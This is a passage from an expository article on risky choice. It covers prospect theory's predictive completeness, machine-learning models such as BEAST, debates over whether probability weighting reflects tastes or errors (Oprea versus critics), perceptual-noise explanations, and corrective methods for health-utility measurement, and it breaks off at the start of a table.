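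Too much flexibility can make predictions worse when there is little data. Two other methods were more flexible than prospect theory but predicted worse, with only 25 average answers to learn from. A program that automatically selects and tunes machine-learning models was 92% complete, and one that searches through scripts written by a language model was 74% complete.

The researchers also gave the task to an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could write and run its own code. It chose a rank-dependent formula for the students' answers in all ten rounds, with a power curve for utility in eight and a slightly modified power curve in the other two. It chose a rank-dependent formula for invented data only 10% of the time. The students' data are public, so the agent may have seen them in training, but its choices suggest that a smooth rank-dependent formula suits these answers in particular.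 The invented data came from random functions that are fairly smooth, so the comparison provides little evidence about which methods would detect a jump.

All these completeness scores come from formulas fitted to answers about the same lotteries they then predict. Einsiedler ran a harder test by drawing prospect theory's parameters from the range that earlier studies suggest instead of fitting them. Completeness for gains, measured from the midpoint, fell from 97% to 64% on average. For losses it fell from 98% to −29%, which is worse than always predicting the midpoint. Einsiedler traces the failure mainly to the two largest lotteries, where people were more cautious than a power curve allows. A smooth curve of another shape might fit those lotteries, so the result is evidence against the power formula but not against smooth curves in general.

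### Machine learning and thousands of choice problems

Twenty-five lotteries are too few to tell whether a new kind of formula would predict better. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and four colleagues published a much larger study, with nearly 10,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. They kept the structure of each theory and used a neural network to find its curves. For expected utility, for example, the network took a prize as input and returned a utility, and they trained it to make the predicted choices match people's as closely as possible. The resulting curves resembled those that economists and psychologists had proposed.

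The best predictions came from a network that was free to look at both gambles together, though it needed a great deal of data to overtake the simpler theories. In its predictions, the value of a gamble could depend on what else was on offer, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory with a fixed reference point allows. The researchers then built a simpler model that did almost as well. It has two utility curves and two weighting curves, and a network decides from the pair of gambles how much to use each. Every one of these curves can be smooth, but no single curve serves for all choices. (Honda and Sun reached a similar conclusion from much smaller experiments.)

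BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), the most successful behavioural model in prediction contests, has no utility curve. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) credits it with reproducing 14 known anomalies and winning two international competitions. In BEAST, as *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes it, a simulated person values each option by adding its expected value, the average of up to three imagined outcomes, and a random error. The imagined outcomes can come from the lottery itself or from a distorted version in which all outcomes are equally likely, only the sign of a payoff matters, or only the worst outcome counts.

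These rules respond abruptly to some changes in payoffs. Someone who looks only at the sign of a payoff treats gains of $1 and $100 alike but reacts sharply when a $1 gain becomes a $1 loss. The forecast is the share of many simulated people (1,500 in *How Many Mechanisms?*) who choose each option. These people differ in their parameters and in the outcomes they imagine, so the share can change gradually even when each person's choice rule has jumps.

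In 2025, Ori Plonsky and colleagues published a model that combines BEAST with machine learning. They gave BEAST's predictions, along with features of each problem, to an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The combined model predicted choices in large data sets better than neural networks trained on those data, and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also generalised well to new experiments.

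*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), an early version of the work, reports results on one competition's risky-choice problems. A system whose only behavioural input was BEAST predicted the share of people choosing an option about as well as the average of 17 people's choices would. BEAST also beat two versions of prospect theory on these problems, although it was fitted to a wider set of problems and they were fitted only to risky choices. The system's decision trees split problems at thresholds, so good predictions did not require smoothness here either. The researchers advise starting from a good descriptive model when data are scarce, which is the argument for the power curve in the first example.

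### The average person and the individual

All these contests after the 1990s mostly measured success at predicting the choices of groups. A forecast that 70% of people will choose a gamble is correct whether seven in ten always choose it or everyone chooses it 70% of the time. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) states that its predicted probabilities are meant to cover both kinds of variation, but an adviser with one client has to separate them.

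In the Zurich data, individual answers varied widely around the average. For a 95% chance of 20 francs, the average certainty equivalent was 15.16 francs, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 20. Across all 50 lotteries, prospect theory's predictions of individual answers had a typical error of 8.2 francs, compared with 8.1 for the best possible prediction that is the same for every student. A formula can therefore be 95% complete and still predict a particular student's answers poorly.

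Einsiedler scored how closely each theory matched the whole spread of answers to each lottery. A perfect match scores 1, and spreading the predictions evenly between the two prizes scores 0. One fitted prospect-theory rule, applied to everyone, scored 0.97 for the average but 0.29 for the spread. When people could have different parameters, prospect theory scored 0.89 for the spread, while expected utility with a power curve scored only 0.19. Smooth formulas can thus describe a varied population quite well if they include a curve over probabilities and let that curve vary between people.

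When an analyst fits a separate curve to each person, the results can depend on assumptions about random errors. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) estimated individual risk aversion with a common method that adds random errors to expected utility. The estimates fell in a narrow range when they assumed errors of the same size for everyone, but many changed substantially when they let the size differ between people. An analyst who assumes equal errors might therefore conclude that people have similar curves when the similarity comes from that assumption.

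A good fit to the average can also hide jumps in individual valuations. Ann and Ben, two simulated people, sort chances into a few broad categories and treat all chances in a category alike. The table shows their certainty equivalents for various chances of winning $100, next to the values from prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

| Chance of $100 | Ann | Ben | Average | Prospect theory |
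|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| 30% | $20 | $34 | $27 | $27 |
| 50% | $40 | $34 | $37 | $37 |
| 70% | $40 | $58 | $49 | $49 |
| 90% | $78 | $58 | $68 | $68 |

The smooth formula matches the average to the nearest dollar at all five chances. But its predictions for Ann and Ben are off by nearly $7 on average, and its predictions about changes are even less reliable. It predicts that an increase from 30% to 50% is worth about $10. The increase is worth $20 to Ann, because it takes her into a higher category, and nothing to Ben. An adviser who relied on the formula might tell Ben to pay $8 for an improvement he doesn't value.

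Interviewing Ann alone might not reveal the jump either. On any given day, her valuation doubles at the boundary between her categories. But if that boundary shifts from day to day between 30% and 50%, an experimenter who averages her answers to remove noise will find a curve that rises smoothly across that range.

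## Whether departures from the curve are tastes or mistakes

A formula can predict a person's choices well without showing whether the person would defend them. Suppose two clients each consider a 90% chance of $100 as good as $78 for certain. The first understands the odds and hates the thought of winning nothing. The second cares only about average winnings but treats a 90% chance as if it were 78%. Both would sell the lottery for $80. The first client should, but the second would give up $10 on average and get nothing he wants in return.

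An analyst should keep the first client's taste in the curve and may remove the second client's mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, prefer the broader term "improvable" to "mistake". A choice is improvable if an adviser with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to calculate would choose differently. A rough guess may be sensible for someone who finds calculation tiring, but an adviser who does the sums can still improve on it.

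### Letting people reconsider

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 students Allais's problem. Students who broke the independence axiom then read a defence of it, and students who obeyed it read a defence of Allais's pattern. All of them could then choose again. A little over half gave Allais's answers at first, and slightly more did so after reading the arguments. In a second experiment, other students read and rated the arguments before choosing, and many still broke the axiom.

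If the Allais pattern were a simple mistake, a clear explanation should have made it less common. But the groups were small, and a student may keep an answer out of pride or because the argument is hard to follow.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a different result in 2022 by first asking participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, with money depending on their answers. The list included standard axioms, such as transitivity and independence, and rules that contradicted them. Participants selected the standard axioms more than 80% of the time and seldom selected the contrary rules, so they were not just agreeing to everything. They then chose between lotteries, and many broke rules they had selected. When the experimenters pointed out a conflict, participants could change their choices, withdraw the rule or leave both unchanged. They changed their choices much more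 often than they withdrew the rule, though many conflicts remained.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They split the axioms into steps small enough to seem obvious, showed students where their choices conflicted with those steps, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better. The exception concerned regret. This suggests that some students cared about what they might have won and did not consider that a mistake.

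These later experiments put more pressure on people than Slovic and Tversky's did. People who learn that their choices conflict with a rule they have just endorsed may suspect that the experimenter wants a correction. The contrary rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's list guard against careless agreement at the start, but not against this later pressure. Slovic and Tversky argued against whatever each student had chosen, so a wish to please would have moved some students toward the rule and others away from it.

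Making a person's answers consistent also doesn't determine the curve. Someone who gives the usual answers to the common-ratio problem with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000 can satisfy the axiom by changing either answer. Choosing the safer option both times implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 80% of the utility of $4,000, while choosing the riskier option both times implies that it is less. An analyst therefore has to record which answer the person changes, and ideally ask again later without mentioning the conflict.

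### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, interprets the two later experiments as evidence that people want to obey the axioms but find lotteries too complicated. He tested this by removing the risk while keeping the complexity. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In a lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, it paid one hundredth of the total in all 100 boxes. With $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten, the lottery had a 90% chance of paying $25, and the mirror paid $22.50 for certain.

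No attitude to risk can justify valuing that mirror at anything but $22.50. But the 184 people in the main experiment undervalued mirrors in which most boxes held $25 and overvalued mirrors in which few boxes did, and the pattern reversed for losses. This is the usual pattern of probability weighting, and on average it was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

To test for loss aversion, Oprea asked how large a gain would make up for a $10 loss when half the boxes held the gain and half held the loss. In a lottery, someone who requires a gain of more than $14 may be afraid of losing. In the mirror, a $14 gain and a $10 loss pay their average of $2 for certain, so refusing means giving up $2. Participants refused such mirrors too, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in lotteries.

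The same people tended to show the patterns in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, people would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% did. Easier arithmetic made little difference, so Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and use a rough rule instead. When 113 students faced stakes five times as high, the patterns in mirrors were weaker relative to those in lotteries, at 82% of the lottery strength for probability weighting and 54% for loss aversion.

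He concludes that these patterns are weak evidence about people's tastes and that analysts should not build them into judgements of welfare. If he is right, prospect theory would still describe choices under risk just as well, and if anything it would also apply to riskless sums that people find hard to evaluate.

### Did participants know that the risk was gone?

Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it like a lottery. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that the experiment had "confused many participants". In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants also violated first-order stochastic dominance five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the median valuations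 of mirrors were correct or nearly correct, but the median valuations of lotteries still showed the familiar pattern.

Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that this result depends on using the median. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuations of mirrors differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts. Both sides can be right if most people value mirrors correctly and those who don't tend to err in the same direction. For example, if six people in ten value a $2.50 mirror correctly, three say $7 and one says $1, the median is $2.50 and the average is $3.70.

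The reply also disputes that errors on the questions show lasting confusion. The questions were meant to teach, and participants had to correct any wrong answer before continuing. In one example, 50 boxes held $16 and 50 held nothing, so the mirror paid $8 for certain, and anyone who saw a 50% chance of $16 had misunderstood. The error rate on such questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants gave lottery-like answers to all three. People who made more errors also showed stronger patterns in lotteries, which carelessness can explain but confusing mirrors with lotteries can't.

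Bernheim and colleagues tested these arguments by having participants choose between a plainly stated sum and a chance of winning $30. The sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in about half the choices and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sum about half the time. In the riskless version, a certain payment replaced the gamble, but participants had to work out how much it was. The table shows how often participants took the plainly stated sum.

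| Condition or group | Against a risky option | Against a riskless option |
|---|---|---|
| Original display | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described both options before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Display like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Same display, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea-style displays, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |
| Oprea-style displays, some comprehension errors | 75% | 58% |

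Clearer instructions nearly eliminated the apparent risk aversion in riskless choices but hardly changed it in risky ones. In the second condition, participants wrote down what each option would pay. In 12% of the riskless tasks they described a payment that varied by chance, and in those tasks they took the stated sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the others. Errors on the practice questions predicted this confusion even though participants had received corrections.

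The last two rows also count against the idea that comprehension errors merely identify careless people who use the same shortcuts in both tasks. Participants who made no errors were slightly more cautious about real risks than the others, though in Oprea's data they were somewhat less cautious. Participants also reported using different methods in the two tasks. In one experiment, 82% said they made calculations in the riskless tasks and 48% in the risky ones.

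Similar behaviour in two tasks can therefore have several causes. Bernheim and colleagues list six, of which three would mean that the risky choices could be improved: similar misunderstandings, shortcuts or errors of calculation. The other three would not mean this, because people may instead mistake the riskless task for a gamble, use their attitude to risk as a shortcut in it, or distrust their own arithmetic. In a further experiment, more than 90% of calculations were correct, but participants sometimes chose the smaller payment anyway. When the second of the two options paid more, they chose it 93% of the time if only the first option required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. When the first option paid more, which option required the calculation made almost no difference.

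The data mainly support the first of these harmless explanations, that people mistake the riskless task for a gamble, and provide more limited evidence for the other two. These results weaken the case for treating ordinary caution as a mistake, but they do not establish that it is a considered taste. The experiments covered caution over small stakes and the common-ratio effect, but not loss aversion or the reversal between gains and losses, so part of Oprea's finding remains untested.

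### Low confidence as a sign of error

Some economists treat a person's doubts about a choice as evidence of a mistake. By that standard, gambling would be the mistake in the risky choices that Bernheim and colleagues studied, because participants took the certain sum in 43% of choices in which they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78% of the others.

The researchers then asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22% had a main reason that implied a better choice was possible, such as having used an unreliable shortcut. Feeling unsure about a gamble therefore doesn't necessarily mean that taking it was a mistake.

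*Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a reply from economists who had used such confidence ratings, says they meant the ratings only as part of a larger body of evidence. In their study of choices over time, the bias they examined was associated with uncertainty about the right choice, inconsistent answers to repeated questions, and similar behaviour in tasks without delay. It was also stronger when the choices were more complicated. Agreement between several methods is better evidence than confidence ratings alone, provided the same confusion does not affect them all.

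### How imprecise perception can bend a curve

None of these experiments explains why errors would follow a smooth curve rather than scatter at random. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) offers an explanation based on vision. People judging the angle of a tilted line give slightly different answers each time, because the signal in the nervous system is noisy. Their average answer is also wrong in a consistent direction. This bias can reduce the total error, because someone with an unreliable signal does better by combining it with prior expectations.

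The same reasoning applies to money. In a simple version of the model, seeing an amount X produces an impression

r = ln X + random error,

where the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation ν. Past experience tells the person that the logarithms of amounts usually lie around some average μ, with standard deviation s. The best estimate of ln X is then

μ + β · (r − μ), with β = s² / (s² + ν²).

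The estimate falls between the usual amount and the impression, and it is closer to the usual amount when the impression is noisier. If s is 1 and ν is 0.5, then β is 0.8 and the median estimate of X is proportional to X^0.8, a smooth concave curve.

Suppose a person wants to maximise their average winnings and must choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. They will take the gamble only if the prize seems at least twice as large as the $10. But a prize k times as large typically seems only k^0.8 times as large, so they are indifferent when k^0.8 = 2, which gives a prize of $23.78. An observer would call this risk aversion, although the person doesn't dislike risk and every dollar is equally useful to them.

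The model also predicts that choices vary. This person would accept a $20 prize about 40% of the time and a $40 prize about 77% of the time, a gradual rise like the one Mosteller and Nogee observed in their dice game. With $1,000 for certain, the required prize is $2,378, the same multiple as before, so caution over small bets does not lead to the absurd refusals in Rabin's theorem. If the noise were half as large, the person would require $20.89 instead of $23.78. The model therefore links the strength of risk aversion to the randomness of choices, a link that is missing from an ordinary utility curve with random errors added.

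Under Khaw and colleagues' model, an adviser with a calculator could improve on the person's choices, even though the person could not do better by intuition. Someone who wants to maximise average winnings should accept any prize above $20. Khaw and colleagues restrict their explanation to small gambles that people judge intuitively, so it gives an adviser no reason to ignore a client's caution about a risk to their home or pension.

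### From noisy probabilities to a weighting function

Probabilities can be noisy too. In Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, the best bid for a chance p of winning X, if the person perceives X exactly but p only roughly, is

E[p | r] · X,

the average value of p given the impression r, multiplied by the prize.

As a rough illustration, suppose a person's impression of a chance is only as reliable as the result of ten random draws, and past experience counts as three more draws, one of them a win. The person's average estimate of a chance p is then (10p + 1)/13, so a 10% chance seems like 15%, a 50% chance like 46% and a 90% chance like 77%. The person overpays for a small chance of a gain and undervalues a large one. With losses, the same estimates make the person too eager to insure against a small chance of a loss and too willing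 to gamble when a loss is likely.

Khaw and colleagues tested a fuller model by asking 28 people to bid several times for each of a set of lotteries that varied in both the probability and the size of the prize. For any given probability, each doubling of the prize lowered the ratio of the bid to the expected value by roughly the same percentage. Prospect theory with a power curve does not predict this, because it implies that people will bid exactly ten times as much for a prize ten times as large. The model fitted best when it included noise in how people perceive the probability, the prize and the possible bids. It also predicts that people will value a lottery differently when they name a price than when they choose between the lottery and a fixed sum.

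A good fit does not prove that perception is the cause, since other curves with random errors might fit just as well. Experiments that change the noise are more informative. Khaw and colleagues cite work in which the distortions grew when experimenters described probabilities less clearly, and shrank when participants could watch several draws. Noise therefore seems to cause at least part of the distortion. The rest could be a taste, or noise that the experimenters did not remove.

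### Why precision might be greatest near 0 and 1

The ten-draw illustration fails at the ends of the scale, where it makes a certain $100 seem worth only $85. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by letting the precision with which people perceive probabilities vary along the scale. In its model, a probability p produces a signal equal to F(p) plus random noise, and people estimate p by combining this signal with their expectations. They can easily tell neighbouring probabilities apart where F is steep.

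Tong and colleagues prove that, when noise is small, the average error has three parts. Estimates move inwards from 0 and 1, because nobody can err beyond those limits. They also move towards values the person expects to see often, and away from regions where perception is precise. This last shift occurs because a signal on the border between a precise region and a vague one is compatible with a wider range of values on the vague side. If precision is greatest near 0 and 1, small probabilities therefore seem larger and large ones smaller, while the distortion disappears at 0 and 1 themselves.

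For the lottery test, the researchers used certainty equivalents from 75 people and 187,150 choices by 153 people. They estimated the expectations and the precision at each probability from the data. Precision was highest near 0 and 1 in both data sets, and the model fitted better than standard weighting functions even after a penalty for its extra flexibility.

The lottery results are weaker evidence about the cause than they appear. Within this model, the usual shape of the weighting function already implies high precision at the ends. A deliberate taste for long shots could produce the same weights, and fitting the model would then misclassify that taste as an effect of perception. The researchers also assumed a power curve for money, so the test can't show whether noise bends that curve too.

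A separate experiment tested the role of expectations directly, but with dots instead of lotteries. Twenty-six people estimated what share of the dots had a given colour, when the true shares clustered around two values. Their estimates shifted towards both values, as the model predicts. An experimenter testing the same mechanism in risky choice would have to change the probabilities people usually encounter and see whether they value the same lotteries differently.

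Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, also trace the curves to noise, but at a later stage. They assume that people read the numbers accurately but make random errors when they combine and compare them. A concave value curve can then increase average winnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a square-root curve widens the gap between 0.04 and 0.09 from 0.05 to 0.10, so a random error is less likely to reverse the comparison. The curve also narrows the gaps between large values, which causes some errors, but in their simulations the benefit was greater.

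When the simulated people cared only about average winnings, the best weighting function was also concave, unlike the one that usually fits human choices. The usual shape appeared only when Juechems and colleagues added a preference for predictable outcomes. In their account, noise bends both curves, but the usual shape of the weighting function also requires that preference, so an analyst who straightened the function completely would remove a taste along with the effects of noise.

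## How biases are corrected and where the corrections become ad hoc

An analyst who believes that loss aversion and probability weighting have distorted a client's answers still needs a utility curve to advise the client. One option is to estimate how far the two effects shifted each answer and undo the shift. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a procedure for this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001), and several later research teams have adopted it. The procedure uses prospect theory to interpret the client's answers and expected utility to work out what the client should do.

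The analyst assumes that the client answered as prospect theory describes, and calculates which utilities would have led to those answers. The analyst then keeps the utilities, sets loss aversion and probability weighting aside, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. (Robert Sugden has suggested treating the result as a consistent substitute for the client's preferences, not as a discovery about them.)

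### From 80% to 51%

Suppose a patient finds living with a chronic illness exactly as good as an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Let the utility of death be 0, that of full health 1 and that of the illness U. If the patient takes the illness as her reference point, full health is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. At her probability equivalent p, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

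w⁺(p) · (1 − U) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight on a loss. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)].

If the patient uses probabilities as stated and λ is 1, this reduces to U = p, the answer under expected utility.

With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, λ is 2.25 and the weights are

w⁺(0.80) = 0.80^0.61 / (0.80^0.61 + 0.20^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.873 / 1.437 = 0.607;

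w⁻(0.20) = 0.20^0.69 / (0.20^0.69 + 0.80^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.329 / 1.282 = 0.257.

| Correction | Calculation | Utility of the illness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.257) | 0.70 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.80 / (0.80 + 2.25 · 0.20) | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 · 0.257) | 0.51 |
| Both, with death as the reference point | 0.607 | 0.61 |

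In the last row, every outcome is a gain compared with death, so loss aversion plays no part.

These differences can change the advice. If a surgeon offers this patient an operation with a 65% chance of success and a 35% chance of death, an analyst who uses 0.80 or 0.70 will advise her to refuse, and one who uses 0.64, 0.61 or 0.51 will advise her to accept.

The correction works perfectly when its assumptions are right. The client described earlier, who valued every dollar equally but gave losses twice the weight of gains, had probability equivalents of 0.40, 0.67 and 0.86 for $2,500, $5,000 and $7,500. With λ set to 2 and no probability weighting, the formula turns these into utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which lie on a straight line, as they should. But another client with no loss aversion could give the same three answers because each extra dollar matters less to him. The formula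 would straighten his curve too, and so remove a real preference. The analyst can't tell from the probability equivalents alone which kind of client he is.

The procedure also attributes the whole change of slope at the reference point to λ, and then removes λ. The corrected curve therefore has no corner there, whatever the client's preferences, so it cannot show whether those preferences were smooth at that point.

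### What the analyst has to decide

No theory says which outcome a person takes as the reference point. The usual argument for using the illness is that it stays fixed while the analyst varies the chance of success. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, add that their instructions asked people to imagine the illness as their present state. Death seems an unlikely reference point for a healthy person filling in a questionnaire, but some people do seem to use full health. Every outcome is then a loss or no change, so λ cancels out and the utility of the illness is 1 − w⁻(0.20), or 0.74. The reference point alone can therefore move the result from 0.51 to 0.74.

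The parameters can come from earlier studies or from the client. Tversky and Kahneman's came from students' choices about money, which may have little in common with a patient's decision about surgery. Harrison and Swarthout note that many researchers assume values from prior studies. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports a median λ of 2 among students in a Dutch health experiment, but a quarter of them had a λ of 1 or less and a quarter had 3.52 or more. If we keep Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions, a λ of 1 gives the illness a utility of 0.70 and a λ of 3.52 gives it 0.40. Applying Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 to everyone would be wrong for most of these students. However, measuring each person's parameters takes much longer (the Dutch sessions lasted about 55 minutes), and errors in the measurements carry over into the corrected utility.

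Even with individual measurements, the analyst has to choose whether to use a formula. Lipman and colleagues corrected the same answers both ways. The average utility of a mild illness fell from 0.75 to 0.51 when they took each student's probability weights directly from the answers and joined the points with straight lines, but only to 0.60 when they fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula.

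Analysts must also decide which effects to remove. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, accept that loss aversion distorts the measurement of health, but point out that it could reflect a real preference. People might, for example, want a health service to put preventing a loss of health ahead of an equal improvement. If the analyst corrects for the patient's probability weighting but not her loss aversion, the patient should accept any operation with a chance of success above 70%.

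The opposite policy is more complicated than the table shows, because the 0.64 for loss aversion alone applies only if the patient doesn't distort probabilities at all. If she does distort them and the analyst regards this as her right, her basic utility for the illness is 0.51, and the analyst has to apply the patient's own weighting functions to the new operation. She should then accept the operation if its chance of success is above about 55%.

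The formula omits some effects. People may pay more attention to whatever they have to state in their answer, which is called scale compatibility. Someone who has to name a number of years may therefore care too much about years and too little about health. None of the corrections discussed here removes this effect.

The last decision is whether loss aversion belongs in the utility function. Tversky and Kahneman's formula includes the loss aversion coefficient, 2.25, in the value curve, so an analyst who kept that curve unchanged would also keep loss aversion. The correction procedure instead assumes a basic utility for each outcome that stays the same when the reference point moves, and treats λ as a separate multiplier. The size of λ then depends on how researchers define it. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, respond to papers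 reporting that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. They argue that the way those papers infer loss aversion from behaviour may mix it with probability weighting and declining sensitivity to larger amounts. A number measured that way would not be the λ that the formula needs.

### Tests of whether corrected methods agree

The first test was whether the correction could close the gap between probability and certainty equivalents. In the 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues applied Tversky and Kahneman's unadjusted parameters to the answers of 48 people, and the systematic gap disappeared. This is a real success because they could not tune the parameters until the two methods matched. They had more freedom with the reference point. For certainty equivalents, theory allowed either the best or the worst outcome, and the data supported the worst.

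The correction worked less well when it was applied to more methods. The experiment with 65 students in Murcia used five kinds of question about the same illness. The table applies the 2001 approach to the median answers for the milder illness over 24 years. It uses Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and counts every year of life equally. The reference point is the illness in the first and third rows and death in the others.

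| What the student stated | Uncorrected utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full health as good as certain illness | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Years of certain illness as good as that gamble | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Healthy years that make the gamble as good as certain illness | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Chance of full health as good as a 35% chance of illness | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Healthy years, at a 35% chance, as good as a 35% chance of illness | 0.46 | 0.46 |

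Four of the five values end up close together, but the fourth row moves in the wrong direction. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the median answer of 17% gets a weight of 0.241 and the 35% chance of illness gets 0.345, so the ratio is 0.70. The first row was 0.19 above the fourth before correction and is 0.30 below it afterwards. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that the students overweighted chances between 10% and 20% less than Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

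They therefore also fitted the parameters to the students' own answers. With two illnesses, three durations and ten possible pairs of methods, there were 60 comparisons.

| How the researchers interpreted the answers | Significant differences out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, every year counting equally | 44 |
| Expected utility with a power curve for years | 45 |
| Prospect theory, borrowed parameters | 33 |
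| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | 15 |

The fall to 15 is less impressive than it looks, because for each student, illness and duration, a computer searched for the four parameters that brought five utilities as close together as possible. Four adjustable parameters make it easy to bring five numbers closer together, yet differences remained. The researchers also tried other reference points for three of the methods and kept death because it gave the closest agreement. The correction becomes ad hoc here, since the researchers used agreement both to choose the parameters and reference point and to support the result.

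Utilities can agree closely and still be useless for advising anyone. Bleichrodt and colleagues had to limit the range of the parameters in their search because, with wider limits, the program sometimes chose extreme values. These values made all five utilities agree very well by putting them close to zero.

### Two methods can agree on the wrong number

Lipman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring loss aversion, probability weighting and the utility of years separately for each of 97 students. They also used a different pair of questions, the probability equivalent (which health economists call the standard gamble) and the time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years are as good as a longer period of illness.

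If 13 healthy years are as good as 20 years ill, the uncorrected utility of the illness is 13/20, or 0.65. But someone who starts from the 20 years of illness may see the seven years given up as a loss. Suppose losses count double and every year counts equally. The gain is better health for 65% of the period, and the loss is 35% of the period in the illness, so

0.65 · (1 − U) = 2 · 0.35 · U,

and U is 0.65/1.35, or 0.48.

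The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and considered three illnesses. The table shows the average utilities.

| Illness | Probability equivalent, uncorrected | Corrected for weighting only | Corrected in full | Time trade-off, uncorrected | Corrected in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
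| Worst | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Before correction, the probability equivalents were higher by about 0.09 to 0.13, and all three differences were statistically significant. After full correction, they were higher by 0.01 to 0.04, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When fitted formulas were used instead of the directly measured curves, differences of about 0.10 remained.

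*The Corrective Approach* raises the possibility that the two methods' corrected values agree only because the correction pulls all values towards the middle of the scale. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the distance between the mildest and the worst illness shrank by about a fifth, while the gap between the two methods shrank by 70% or more.

A more serious difficulty is that the two methods agree at more than one level. The correction for loss aversion has almost the same form in both, so it lowers both sets of values and, on its own, left the gap between them at about 0.10. The convergence came mainly from correcting for probability weighting, which affects only the probability equivalents. For the two milder illnesses, making only that correction and leaving the time trade-offs alone gives close agreement, at about 0.65 and 0.60. Full correction gives close agreement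 too, but about 0.15 lower. Agreement between the methods doesn't show which level is right, because a bias they share doesn't create a gap between them.

The lower level is hard to believe. The mildest illness involved only slight problems with walking and usual activities. At a utility of 0.51, an analyst would advise someone with these problems to accept a treatment with a 45% risk of death. The official Dutch value for this state, from a survey of the general population, is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues expect that their young, healthy sample explains part of the difference, and they call for further checks on the corrected values.

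Van Osch and colleagues had 43 people judge six states of rheumatoid arthritis. They corrected each probability equivalent in three ways, treating the outcomes as all gains, all losses, or a mixture of the two with the illness as the reference point. The gains correction agreed best with the time trade-offs, but the researchers thought the mixed correction described people's thinking better. Because the mixed correction gave much lower values, they concluded that the time trade-offs were too high. An analyst who cared only about agreement would have chosen the gains correction and concluded that the time trade-offs were about right.

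These choices affect health budgets. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of full health. *The Corrective Approach* considers a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores patients with the middle illness to full health. With the uncorrected values, each quality-adjusted life year costs about €50,600 using time trade-offs and €68,000 using probability equivalents. With the corrected values, it costs about €36,000 or €37,000. A health service with a limit of €40,000 per quality-adjusted life year would pay for the treatment only if it used the corrected values.

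### Asking people which value is theirs

In *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023) asked 66 German students in video interviews to make time trade-offs for three illnesses. The researchers measured each student's loss aversion, assumed a standard curve for the utility of years, and calculated corrected values. They then explained what the numbers meant, showed each student the uncorrected and corrected values, and asked which better reflected the student's view of the illness. Finally, students placed the illness on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

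| | Mildest illness | Middle illness | Worst illness |
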